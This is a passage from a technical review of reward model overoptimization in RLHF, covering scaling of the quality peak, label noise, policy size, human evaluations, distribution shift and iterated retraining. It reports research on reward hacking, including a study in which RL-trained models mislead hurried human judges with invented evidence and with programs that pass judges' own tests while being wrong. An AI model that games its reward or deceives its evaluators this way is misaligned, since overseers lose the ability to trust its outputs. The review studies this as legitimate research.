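|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Clean | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Clean | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The poor fits for M and √M show that returns to data diminish very sharply. The choice between √(log M) and log M is much closer. With clean labels, statistical tests favor √(log M) for the two larger proxies but cannot separate the two forms for the smallest. With noisy labels, log M fits the smallest proxy slightly better. The theory is a better reason than the fits to prefer √(log M), but it assumes normally distributed gold rewards, and the rewards for the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues inspected were visibly skewed.

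Under the law, more data helps very slowly. The square root of log M is 2.5 at 600 comparisons and 3.6 at 300,000, so multiplying the data by 500 raises it by only 40 percent. If the fit held at larger M, the same gain again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. The rival form, log M, would give about a third more improvement at 1.2 billion comparisons, so the conclusion hardly depends on which formula is right.

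The law also implies that the KL budget should grow like log M, because the gain stops growing once K exceeds roughly log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. With ten times as much data, the budget should increase by about 2.3 nats. The KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log n − 1, so n can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

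The rule does not give the budget's starting level, which depends on the unknown p. This level shifts by log p, so it is 4.6 nats lower if p is 0.01 than if p is 1. The experiments don't test the rule directly, because Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurred. Their largest n, 8,192, corresponds to 8 nats. If p were close to 1, the recommended budget would exceed 8 nats at only a few thousand comparisons, and the true peaks for larger datasets could lie beyond the range they searched.

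The number of comparisons also doesn't measure their relevance. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on four public preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. Enlarging a dataset often did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it, and training on 10,000 examples from one dataset gave better results than training on 140,000 from another. The paper did not optimize any policy against these models, so its results don't show how the choice of data affects the peak.

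### Validation loss as a guide to the peak

If a reward model's validation loss, measured on held-out comparisons, predicted its peak, developers could skip the expensive work of measuring how gold reward changes with optimization. Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with equal validation loss would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size or the amount of data they were trained on. They call their plot of validation loss against gold reward at n = 1,000 weak evidence for this.

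Later results suggest that a reward model's validation loss or accuracy doesn't reliably predict how well its policy will turn out. Coste and colleagues trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on identical data, changing only the random seed. The one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it trains. In one test by Raychev and colleagues, a Thinking judge that agreed with the gold model on 79.2 percent of held-out pairs trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge that agreed on 82.3 percent.

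The reward model's accuracy still matters. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a policy trained on a perfectly accurate reward reached a given level of true reward at a much smaller KL divergence than one trained on a less accurate reward. But validation accuracy averages over ordinary responses, while the peak depends on the reward model's errors on the unusual responses that optimization makes more likely, as in Gans's three-response example.

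### Label noise

Gao and colleagues used deterministic labels, but human annotators often disagree. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) report in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in the data from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed on about 65 percent of the hardest comparisons and 80 percent of the easiest.

Experimenters add label noise in two ways. Coste and colleagues reversed 25 percent of the labels, regardless of how far apart the two responses were. Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6 percent of their 300,000 labels. Under Bradley–Terry sampling, most of the errors fall on close pairs, where they do little harm. When one response leads by 3 points, the label is wrong only 5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent under uniform flipping.

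Label noise clearly worsened the decline in Coste and colleagues' best-of-n experiments. With clean labels, they found overoptimization hard to observe even at n = 12,500 (8.4 nats), although some individual reward models showed it. They used noisy labels to make it visible when reproducing Gao and colleagues' curves, a choice consistent with earlier experiments in AlpacaFarm, a simulation of human feedback. Averaging the scores of five reward models prevented a best-of-n decline with clean labels but not with noisy ones.

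The five models also disagreed much more when their labels were noisy, even though they had all learned from the same data. This suggests that noise gives each model its own errors. Best-of-n against a single model is then more likely to select a response that the model overrates.

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this damage. Shen and colleagues flipped more and more of the labels in their four datasets and found that accuracy barely fell until 30 to 40 percent were wrong. With 30 percent flipped, the reward models kept 79 to 95 percent of their original accuracy. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench fell only from 84 to 76 percent when half its labels were random.

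Shen and colleagues' models became less confident, as the predicted probability that the better response would win moved toward one half. The Bradley–Terry formula shows why. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, even an obviously better response wins only 75 percent of its comparisons, so the best-fitting score lead is log(0.75/0.25), or 1.1 points, however large the real difference. Shrinking all the scores leaves the ranking intact, so it does not affect best-of-n. Best-of-n gets worse when the remaining errors reorder the highest-scoring responses, and an average over typical pairs barely reflects that reordering.

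In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, label noise only slowed the gain. The peak still grew with data in the same pattern, although the fits were looser, with R² between 0.947 and 0.963. Their theory predicts this because the upper bound on the gain is the same with or without Bradley–Terry noise, and noise lowers only the constant in the gain that their construction guarantees. The errors average out with enough comparisons, and Aouad and colleagues suggest that the fits were looser because this takes more data.

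*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) tested DPO with noisy labels on a planning task. DPO policies beat the responses of a larger model, PaLM 2-L, in 83.0 percent of comparisons when 10 percent of the labels were flipped, and in 79.6 percent when 30 percent were flipped. The supervised model had won only 47.7 percent, so DPO kept most of its benefit at the higher noise level. These are final scores, so they don't show whether noise made the policies peak earlier.

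Unlike random label flipping, disagreement among people often marks a close call. Gooding and Mansoor selected four sets of 2,000 comparisons from the summarization data: one with the highest agreement among annotators, one with the lowest, one with a range of agreement levels, and one random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and used each model to train a small summarizer.

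The set with a spread of agreement levels gave the most accurate reward model and the best summaries, and the lowest-agreement set gave the worst of both. The highest-agreement set produced an accurate reward model, but training against it did not improve two of the three measures of summary quality. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that a reward model learns mostly superficial differences from unanimous comparisons. They measured summary quality with ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a human-written summary, so the experiment shows which data was better for training but not how much optimization each reward model could withstand.

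Some labels in real datasets are probably mistakes. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) ranks training pairs by how strongly the chosen response is preferred. The weakest 20 percent harmed the reward model, and reversing their labels improved it. Such errors are concentrated in particular pairs, a pattern that neither uniform flipping nor Bradley–Terry sampling reproduces.

### Policy size

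One might expect a larger policy to overoptimize sooner, because it can produce a wider range of responses and should more quickly find those the reward model overrates. Enlarging the policy with the reward model fixed also looks much like shrinking the reward model with the policy fixed, which does make the peak come earlier.

Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, as expected given that it had less room to improve. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same throughout. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. After the same number of RL steps, the larger policy had reached a lower KL divergence than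 the smaller one.

Gao and colleagues offer one tentative explanation, based on the mathematical similarity between RL with a KL penalty and updating a prior belief on new evidence. The reference policy acts as the prior, so a larger policy may start from a better model of the human demonstrations without optimizing any harder against the reward model.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that testing two policy sizes cannot show much. The policies differed by a factor of 5, while the reward models in their main experiment spanned a factor of 1,000. The coefficients followed the logarithm of reward model size, so a fivefold range would have shown less than a quarter of that trend. The best-of-n curve is also nearly flat around its peak, so a modest shift would be hard to detect. Later researchers have nevertheless relied on the result. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) cites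 it as part of the justification for testing only one small policy. Lambert's textbook even lists larger policies among the proposed remedies, on the grounds that they have more room to raise the reward while staying close to the reference policy.

The newest sweep found that policy size can greatly affect the peak, depending on the judge. Raychev and colleagues trained policies of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters against judges of 4 billion parameters. With the Thinking judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the recorded run of about 460 steps, and the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320. The 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak but began to decline first, around step 130.

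The 4-billion policy's decline was overoptimization in the strict sense, because its rating by its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. At those gold ratings, the earlier version would beat the later one about 85 percent of the time. With the Answer-Only judge, by contrast, larger policies reached higher gold ratings, and the largest was still improving at step 450.

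This doesn't directly contradict Gao and colleagues, because Raychev and colleagues measured training steps, not KL divergence. An 8-billion-parameter policy that moved away from its reference policy faster would peak at an earlier step even if the peak lay at the same KL divergence. Their stored KL measurements are too uncertain to show whether the peak lay at the same divergence. The gold model was also an Answer-Only judge from the same Qwen3 family as the other judges, so it may have shared preferences with the Answer-Only judges. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare stories from the best policies of each kind, it preferred the Answer-Only story in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to even.

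Evidence from graded checklists is closer to Gao and colleagues' result. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against the same weak grader. A panel of stronger models rejected some of the criteria that the grader newly credited, and the share it rejected grew at a similar rate for all three sizes.

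## Does the effect hold under real human judgment?

Most of the curves described so far measure quality with a model instead of human judges. A few experiments have had people evaluate optimized policies, and they show the same rise and fall. These experiments are much narrower in scope than the gold-model experiments, though, and one of them shows that human approval can rise while quality stays the same.

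### What a gold model leaves out

Gao and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation of their setup, which is that it captures the mismatch between a reward model and its labels but not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. They cite the example of a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes a similar problem in an earlier project, where labelers rated the trained model's summaries highly but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. An experiment with a gold model can't reproduce this problem, because it defines quality as whatever the gold model scores highly.

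Gao and colleagues also warn that different reward models' scores may be substantially correlated. Their gold and proxy models all belonged to the GPT-3 family, so they may have scored the same responses too highly. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, both models share an error with a variance of 0.25, and the proxy has an additional error with a variance of 0.25. If all three are independent and normally distributed, optimization that raises the proxy reward by 3 points raises quality by 2 points and each error by 0.5. The gold reward then rises by 2.5 points, so the experiment overstates the improvement in quality and finds a proxy–gold gap of 0.5, although the gap between proxy reward and true quality is 1.

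A gold model can also make the decline look worse than it is. Like the proxy, it was trained on ordinary responses, so its scores may be wrong for the strange ones that heavy optimization produces.

The gold model's labels are noise-free, so they don't reflect how much people can disagree. Gooding and Mansoor give an example in which 22 annotators split 11 to 11 between two summaries of the same Reddit post.

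Newer work has not removed these limits. Raychev and colleagues (October 2026) restrict their conclusions to what holds "under our learned Gold reference".

### People rating summaries

The earliest human test came two years before the gold-model experiments. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI researchers used RL to optimize a range of policies against one reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries of Reddit posts with the original posters' own summaries.

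Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, human preference fell short of what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two became anti-correlated, so people tended to prefer the policies with lower scores. This is overoptimization in the strict sense, as judged by people. The policies covered a very wide range, including one 250 nats from the supervised model, more than ten times as far as the paper's final policies.

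The researchers did not fit a formula to this curve. Its vertical axis is the share of comparisons won, which must stay between zero and 100 percent, so the formulas for gold reward don't apply to it directly. The Bradley–Terry model can convert a win rate into a difference in reward. For example, people preferred the final 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the post authors' own 61 percent of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.45 points.

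The labelers were fairly reliable by the standards of the task. They agreed with the researchers on 77 percent of a sample of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73 percent. When the researchers discussed comparisons before deciding, their agreement rose to about 95 percent, which suggests that much of their disagreement came from overlooking things rather than from differences in taste.

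The same study tested best-of-n with human judges, up to n = 2,048, or 6.6 nats, using either a learned reward model or ROUGE, a word-overlap score, to select summaries. Quality peaked sooner and much lower under ROUGE than under any of the reward models, then fell much faster. ROUGE agreed with labelers on about 57 percent of comparisons between the supervised models' summaries, but on only about 50 percent, no better than chance, when the summaries came from policies trained on human feedback. A learned reward model still agreed with labelers on 62 percent of those. Under human judgment, then, a poorer proxy does peak earlier and lower, at least when the two proxies differ this much.

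In another human evaluation of best-of-n, people preferred the selected answers of the question-answering model *WebGPT* to those of the human demonstrators 56 percent of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69 percent of the time. These results cover one policy and one value of n, so they show that best-of-n can work well but not which n works best.

### Human, noisy and consistent feedback

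*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared three sources of feedback on an initial 7-billion-parameter language model's responses to 10,000 instructions. The first was a group of crowdworkers screened for agreement with the researchers' judgments. The second was a simulated pool of 13 annotators, built from several language models and prompts, with 25 percent of its training labels reversed at random. The third was a single prompt to GPT-4.

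They trained a reward model on each set and optimized against it with increasing strength, using RL, best-of-n and expert iteration, which trains the policy on the responses that best-of-n selects. The same kind of annotator that had labeled the set then compared the resulting responses with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model. The simulated annotators' preferences were not randomly reversed during evaluation.

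With human feedback, policies won more comparisons as their proxy reward rose, up to a point, and then won fewer. The noisy pool produced the same pattern. With GPT-4 feedback, the win rate did not decline, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than RL, although human judges had ranked RL higher, with a win rate of 55.1 percent against 50.7 percent for best-of-1,024.

The table below also shows how often a single verdict differed from the majority of three others, and how often human judges preferred responses from an RL policy trained on each kind of feedback over Davinci003's.

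| Source of feedback | Verdicts that departed from the majority | Decline observed | Human win rate of the RL policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | Yes | 55% |
| Simulated pool with reversed labels | 43% | Yes | 43% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 10% | No | 50% |

The supervised model that all three policies started from had a human win rate of 44 percent, so people saw no improvement from training on the noisy pool.

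GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human annotators about as often as another person did, 65 percent of the time against 66, so poor judgment does not explain why its labels failed to produce the decline. Its labels were more consistent than people's, however. Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which the policy can exploit sooner. When they removed parts of the simulator, the decline was strongest with both the 13 annotators and the random reversals, but it also seemed to appear with the reversals alone.

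Noise can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues saw clear declines with noise-free labels, though with much smaller reward models and far larger n. Together with Coste and colleagues' results, this suggests that noise-free labels delay the peak but don't eliminate it.

The GPT-4 condition had another weakness because GPT-4 both supplied the training labels and graded the results. The policy could score higher by learning GPT-4's own preferences, whether or not people shared them. Human ratings show that the GPT-4-trained policy did improve, from 44 to 50 percent. But they cover only one stage of its training, so they don't show whether people would have seen a decline later.

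In the same experiments, the 7-billion-parameter RL policy did better with human judges than ChatGPT, winning 55.1 percent of comparisons against the common opponent to ChatGPT's 52.9 percent. Dubois and colleagues attribute this surprising result to length. They had asked ChatGPT for answers under 1,000 characters, and the crowdworkers preferred longer ones. Optimization had exploited the same preference, as best-of-16 roughly doubled the average response length from 278 to 570 characters.

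### A non-synthetic test without people

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran what they call a non-synthetic test, training a 7-billion-parameter reward model on a public preference dataset instead of a gold model's labels. They then optimized one policy with ordinary RL and another with their own method, which penalizes wording that is very unlikely given the reward model's training data. They compared versions of each policy from two stages of training and reported the results as Elo ratings.

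| Policy | Elo rating | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1178 | – |
| Ordinary RL, step 79 | 1182 | 50.8% |
| Ordinary RL, step 158 | 1164 | 46.8% |
| Penalized RL, step 79 | 1225 | 57.5% |
| Penalized RL, step 158 | 1254 | 61.5% |

The proxy reward rose throughout both runs. Under ordinary RL, the Elo rating rose slightly and then fell, as expected. GPT-4o made all the comparisons behind these ratings, although Dai and colleagues discuss them as human evaluation. The test therefore replaced one model judge with another, and they acknowledge that models judge more consistently than people do.

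The fall in the Elo rating was small, though they call it severe. A drop of 18 Elo points means the later version should win about 47.5 percent of comparisons with the earlier one. Most of the published win rates are multiples of 1/252 or half that, which suggests the test set had about 250 prompts. With so few, chance would typically move a win rate by about 3 percentage points. The improvement under the penalized method is much larger than this, so the judge could detect real differences, but the fall under ordinary RL could easily be noise.

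### When approval rises and correctness does not

In all these tests, someone's preference defines quality. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, instead chose tasks with known correct answers, so they could check the human judges as well as the policy. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Groups of three to five people had established the correct answers without time limits. In the other task, a model wrote a program, which was correct if it passed a full set of tests.

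Wen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with RL, then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 computing students to judge the outputs. The judges had 3 minutes for each answer and 10 minutes for each program, and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training. The researchers paid more for correct verdicts.

Training the model made the judges accept more of its outputs as correct. For question answering, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences and by 6.0 points with one trained on judgments of similar answers. For programming, it rose by 14.3 points. Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings.

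The judges also became less accurate. With the second question-answering reward model, their error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent, which is worse than random guessing because each question had only two options. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 41.0 percent of the wrong answers before training and 65.1 percent after.

The programming experiment suggests how this happened. In a pilot study, the judges ran an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the full set. This reward predicted human verdicts better than true correctness did (correlation 0.59 against 0.49) and nearly as well as one person's verdicts predicted another's (0.63). RL then produced partly wrong programs that passed the judges' own tests and were harder to read. In question answering, the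 trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

These runs would look successful if human approval were the gold reward. Measured by correctness, they show a growing gap between proxy and quality, but not overoptimization in the strict sense, because correctness did not fall. Wen and colleagues measured only the start and end of training, so the experiment can't show whether correctness peaked in between, but it does show that hurried human raters can fail to notice when a policy stops improving. A gold-reward curve based on human ratings may therefore place the peak too late, especially when judges don't have enough time to check the answers.

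### How much of the formulas people have confirmed

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) ran the most direct human test of a formula in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. Instead of collecting new ratings, they used texts that several people had already rated, including summaries, machine translations and short stories. They treated one person's ratings as the proxy and the average of the others' ratings as the gold reward. They then reweighted the texts with the exponential formula from Gans's example, increasingly favoring those with high proxy scores, and calculated how the average gold reward changed.

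For small amounts of optimization, they prove that the gain is approximately

A√KL + B × KL.

This has the same form as the best-of-n formula, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. The coefficient A equals √2 times the standard deviation of the gold reward times its correlation with the proxy. If the correlation is perfect, the first term equals the ceiling σ√(2K) that Aouad and colleagues proved. B depends on how quality varies among the texts with extreme proxy scores, and a negative B means that the gains are beginning to level off.

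Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30 percent of the texts and predicted the gains on the rest. Predictions using both terms were more accurate than those based on A alone or on the reliability of the ratings alone. The approach worked as well when GPT-4o supplied the proxy scores and people supplied the gold ones.

However, the test stopped at a KL divergence of 0.10 nats. Even best-of-2 reaches 0.19 nats, and the peaks in the gold-model experiments typically occur at several nats. Close to the starting point, the first two terms of a series approximate almost any smooth curve, so success there is little evidence for the formula's shape near the peak. Choi and colleagues make no claim about that region and note that a negative B does not predict an eventual decline. When they trained real policies with DPO, the gain was about half of what the reweighting predicted at the same KL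 divergence, and they measured it with a fixed reward model rather than human judgments.

Human evidence on what moves the peak is mostly indirect. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on new human judgments by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8 points. More data and larger reward models also helped in the gold-model experiments, but accuracy doesn't reliably predict how far a policy can be optimized before quality falls. The evidence that noisy labels cause harm is more direct, because people judged the policy from Dubois and colleagues' noisy pool to be no better than its starting model. None of these studies measured α and β from human ratings at the distances where quality peaks, so the finding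 that the coefficients change smoothly with reward model size rests on gold models alone.

Cost no longer fully explains this gap. Dubois and colleagues paid $242 to have people compare one policy with its opponent on 805 instructions. At that price, measuring ten points on the curve for each of seven reward models would cost about $17,000. Precision is the bigger obstacle. Each of those win rates had a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, nearly as large as the drop just past the peak in Gans's example, and halving that error would quadruple the cost.

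## Does the reward model fail because the policy leaves its training data?

A common explanation for the decline in true quality is that the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. Annotators usually compare responses from the reference policy, so the reward model learns to judge that policy's outputs. Optimization then produces different outputs, which the reward model judges badly, and its errors push the policy further in the wrong direction. Researchers call this mismatch between training data and later inputs distribution shift. The resulting failure on unfamiliar outputs is an example of extremal Goodhart, a form of Goodhart's law. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) describes the shift as worsening errors that the reward model already has because limited data can only approximate human values.

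Researchers can test this explanation by measuring the reward model's accuracy on samples from successive checkpoints, which are saved versions of the policy, to see whether it falls. They can also retrain the reward model on comparisons of the policy's newer responses and see whether the decline shrinks. Without new labels, they can give more weight to old comparisons that resemble the policy's current responses.

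### Accuracy on the policy's new responses

Dai, Chen and colleagues, whose penalized form of RL appeared in the previous section, measured the proxy's accuracy directly. They collected the responses that policies generated during RL and looked for tokens (words or word fragments) that a model of the preference data would not have produced at that position. They paired each response with one from the initial policy and treated a gold model's preference as correct. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9 percent of pairs when the response contained no such token, about the same as on its ordinary test set, but on only 58.1 percent when the response contained one. The share of responses containing such tokens grew during training.

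The result fits the hypothesis, but accuracy can also fall for reasons other than distribution shift. A policy optimized against a reward model mostly writes responses that the reward model prefers to the initial ones. On those pairs, the reward model is right only when the optimized response really is better, so its measured accuracy partly reflects how good the policy is.

Gans's three-response example shows that a reward model's accuracy can collapse even when the policy gives no unfamiliar responses. The reward model stays fixed, and best-of-n can only return responses that the reference policy already gives. The table shows how often the reward model correctly ranks two different responses drawn from the best-of-n policy.

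| n | Pairs ranked correctly | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 0.743 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.808 |
| 4 | 41% | 0.844 |
| 8 | 2% | 0.824 |

As n grows, best-of-n soon stops returning response 2, which the reward model correctly ranks below response 1. Most of the remaining pairs consist of responses 1 and 3, which the reward model always ranks wrongly. Its accuracy is already below chance at n = 4, where true quality peaks. Measurements taken during a run therefore can't distinguish mistakes about new kinds of responses from old mistakes that selection has made more common.

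### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that distribution shift harms reward models even with unlimited data. A reward model generally can't match human preferences exactly, so training finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on the reference policy's responses. These may not be the best parameters for a later policy's responses. After the first policy update, the reward model's parameters are therefore generally inconsistent, meaning that they don't converge to the best parameters for the current policy's responses however much data is used.

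Suppose, for example, that quality depends only on a response's length x and equals 2x − x², which peaks at x = 1, and that the reward model can represent only straight lines. If the reference policy's lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting line has a slope of +1, no matter how many responses the researchers collect. The policy learns to write longer responses, and the predicted reward keeps rising with length after quality has begun to fall. If the lengths were instead spread evenly between 1 and 2, the best-fitting line would have a slope of −1. A reward model that could represent the curve would not have this problem, so the argument depends on both the shift and a reward model too simple for the true reward.

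Importance weighting corrects for the shift by multiplying each old comparison's loss by

w = [π(A) / π₀(A)] × [π(B) / π₀(B)],

where π₀ is the reference policy, π is the current policy, and A and B are the two responses. A judge's preference between A and B doesn't depend on which policy wrote them, so it cancels out of the ratio. On average, the weighted loss on old pairs equals the ordinary loss on pairs from the current policy. Developers can compute both policies' probabilities, so they need no new labels.

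The weights can become extreme because a response's probability is a product over its tokens. If the current policy makes each of 50 tokens 10 percent more likely, the whole response becomes about 117 times as likely, and a pair of such responses gets a weight of about 13,800. A few comparisons then dominate the training. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the error grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight is ten times larger, keeping the bound the same therefore takes a hundred times as many comparisons.

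To limit this problem, they raised the weights to the power 0.001 in their main language-model experiments, which turns a weight of 13,800 into 1.01. They retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples and then measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original reference policy. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labeled the data and judged the results.

Averaged over three runs on summarization, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 62.9 percent of the time after ordinary RL and 73.6 percent after three stages of the corrected method. Three other policies gained between 9 and 28 percentage points. Gains on chatbot instructions were only about 3 points.

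Most of this improvement may not come from the weighting. In single runs with the 1-billion-parameter policy, Ackermann and colleagues changed parts of the method separately:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 59.6% |
| Original reward model, KL penalty measured from the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL penalty's starting point improved the policy, even though it let the policy go further from the reference policy. That should have hurt if the original, uncorrected reward model were unreliable at those distances, so the reward model was still useful there. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty also improved the policy, but by less than the full method did.

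The strength of the weighting made little consistent difference. Powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3, 70.0, 74.3 and 72.2 percent, against 64.4 percent for ordinary RL. No experiment included a reward model retrained with equal weights, so some of the extra gain could come from replacing one reward model with another that has different random errors.

The theory had more support in a small demonstration with two-dimensional actions, a tiny reward model and unflattened weights. The reward model's accuracy on the policy's own samples fell as the policy moved and recovered after reweighting, and after three stages the policy was close to the optimum. Reweighting can therefore work, but the language-model experiments flattened the weights so much that they barely applied it.

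Huang and colleagues also update the reward model during RL without new labels. They feed the policy's internal activations into the reward model's scoring layer, then train that layer on pairs of the responses the reward model scored highest and lowest. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, rose by 5.2 to 8.0 points. But if the reward model overrates the response it scored highest, training on the pair reinforces the error, so the gain is weak evidence that the update corrected errors caused by distribution shift.

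### Retraining on new comparisons

New labels can correct mistakes that reweighting can't. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* repeated the cycle of collecting comparisons, training a reward model and optimizing a policy four times. In each round, the latest policy (410 million parameters) answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a gold model (7 billion parameters) labeled the pairs. The main experiments used 70-million-parameter reward models, and most settings had eight runs.

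The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, and the gold reward at a given KL divergence rose. In the first round, the gold reward became negative beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth, policies that restarted from the reference policy kept it positive there. But the gains became small after about three rounds, and the gold reward still declined slightly at high KL divergence in every design.

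Training on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, though, this training set was four times as large as in the first, and more data raises the peak gold reward wherever it comes from. The experiments that kept the training set at a constant size are better evidence for distribution shift. They also improved substantially on the first round, so the source of the comparisons mattered as well as their number.

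The starting policy also mattered, and restarting every round from the reference policy was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round's weights overoptimized, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with newly trained reward models. Their outputs had lost variety, and RL can reinforce only responses that a policy still produces. Starting partway between the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement on average, but did not rescue the runs that had overoptimized badly, where the policy was damaged as well as the reward model.

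Retraining is not guaranteed to produce a reward model that stays accurate on the policy trained against it. The known conditions for steady convergence require that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's outputs, and the paper notes that RL generally violates this. The paper also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. They moved closer at first but diverged again at high KL divergence in every round, which the average scores partly concealed.

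### A predicted gain from k rounds

Gao and colleagues used their RL formula to predict what retraining should achieve. They made two simplifying assumptions: that α and β stay the same in every round, and that the distances covered in successive rounds add up. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, each contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding them gives

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The gain over a single round is therefore βd log k. With the invented coefficients used earlier (α = 1, β = 0.4), four rounds would raise the gold reward at d = 4.5 from 1.79 to 4.29. The peak would also be k times as far from the reference policy and k times as high, since each round could repeat the first round's best result.

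Gao and colleagues note that this can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds, because their formula should fail at short distances. Aouad and colleagues proved a ceiling of 1.41d for normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1. With the same coefficients and d = 4.5, the predicted gold reward exceeds that ceiling from 13 rounds onward, so the formula could fail that soon.

The effect in the four-round experiment went in the direction the formula predicts, but the experiment doesn't test the formula. Each round ran for the full 6,000 steps instead of covering a fraction of a fixed distance. The best design restarted from the reference policy each round, so distances did not add up, and it kept enlarging the training set, so there is no reason to expect α and β to stay constant. The designs that continued from the previous policy came closer to meeting the assumption that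 distances add up, but they did worse, partly because the policy had passed its peak before the next round began.

The slowdown after three rounds is compatible with the formula, because log k rises by 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29 over the second, third and fourth rounds. Many other curves with diminishing returns would look similar.

The formula also leaves out a drawback of more frequent retraining. Ackermann and colleagues found that retraining after every 25,000 or 50,000 samples gave lower gold rewards at the same KL divergence than retraining after every 100,000. They suspect that the part of the RL algorithm that predicts future rewards needs time to adjust to each new reward model. This is a reason to doubt that ever shorter rounds would keep helping, though it doesn't refute the prediction, because their method uses no new labels.

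### Why benchmark accuracy is a poor guide

Benchmark accuracy has the same weakness as accuracy on held-out comparisons, because neither is measured mainly on the responses that optimization favors. To measure how much this matters, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* trained ten 8-billion-parameter reward models on data with different shares of reversed labels. Each model in turn served as the gold standard for the other nine. The researchers compared each proxy's accuracy on RewardBench with the improvement from optimizing against it, as a fraction of the improvement from optimizing the gold model directly.

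The rank correlation between accuracy and this outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for RL with PPO. The ordinary correlations were 0.75 and 0.64, so accuracy explained about 57 and 41 percent of the variance. This is probably a favorable case for accuracy as a predictor, because the models differed only in label noise.

Accuracy explains far less when the reward models come from different sources. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied 14 publicly available reward models for mathematics, where correct answers provide a gold standard. They fitted the best-of-n formula to the proxy and gold curves up to n = 1,024 and defined the degree of overoptimization, γ, as the area between the curves divided by the area under the gold curve. γ is zero when the curves coincide, and it can be large even if true quality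 never falls.

Kim and colleagues then tried 16 ways of building a benchmark and calculated how much of the variation in γ each one explained (r²). The table gives the results for five of them, using a policy specialized in mathematics.

| Correct answers | Wrong answers | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| One human solution | One from an early GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 |
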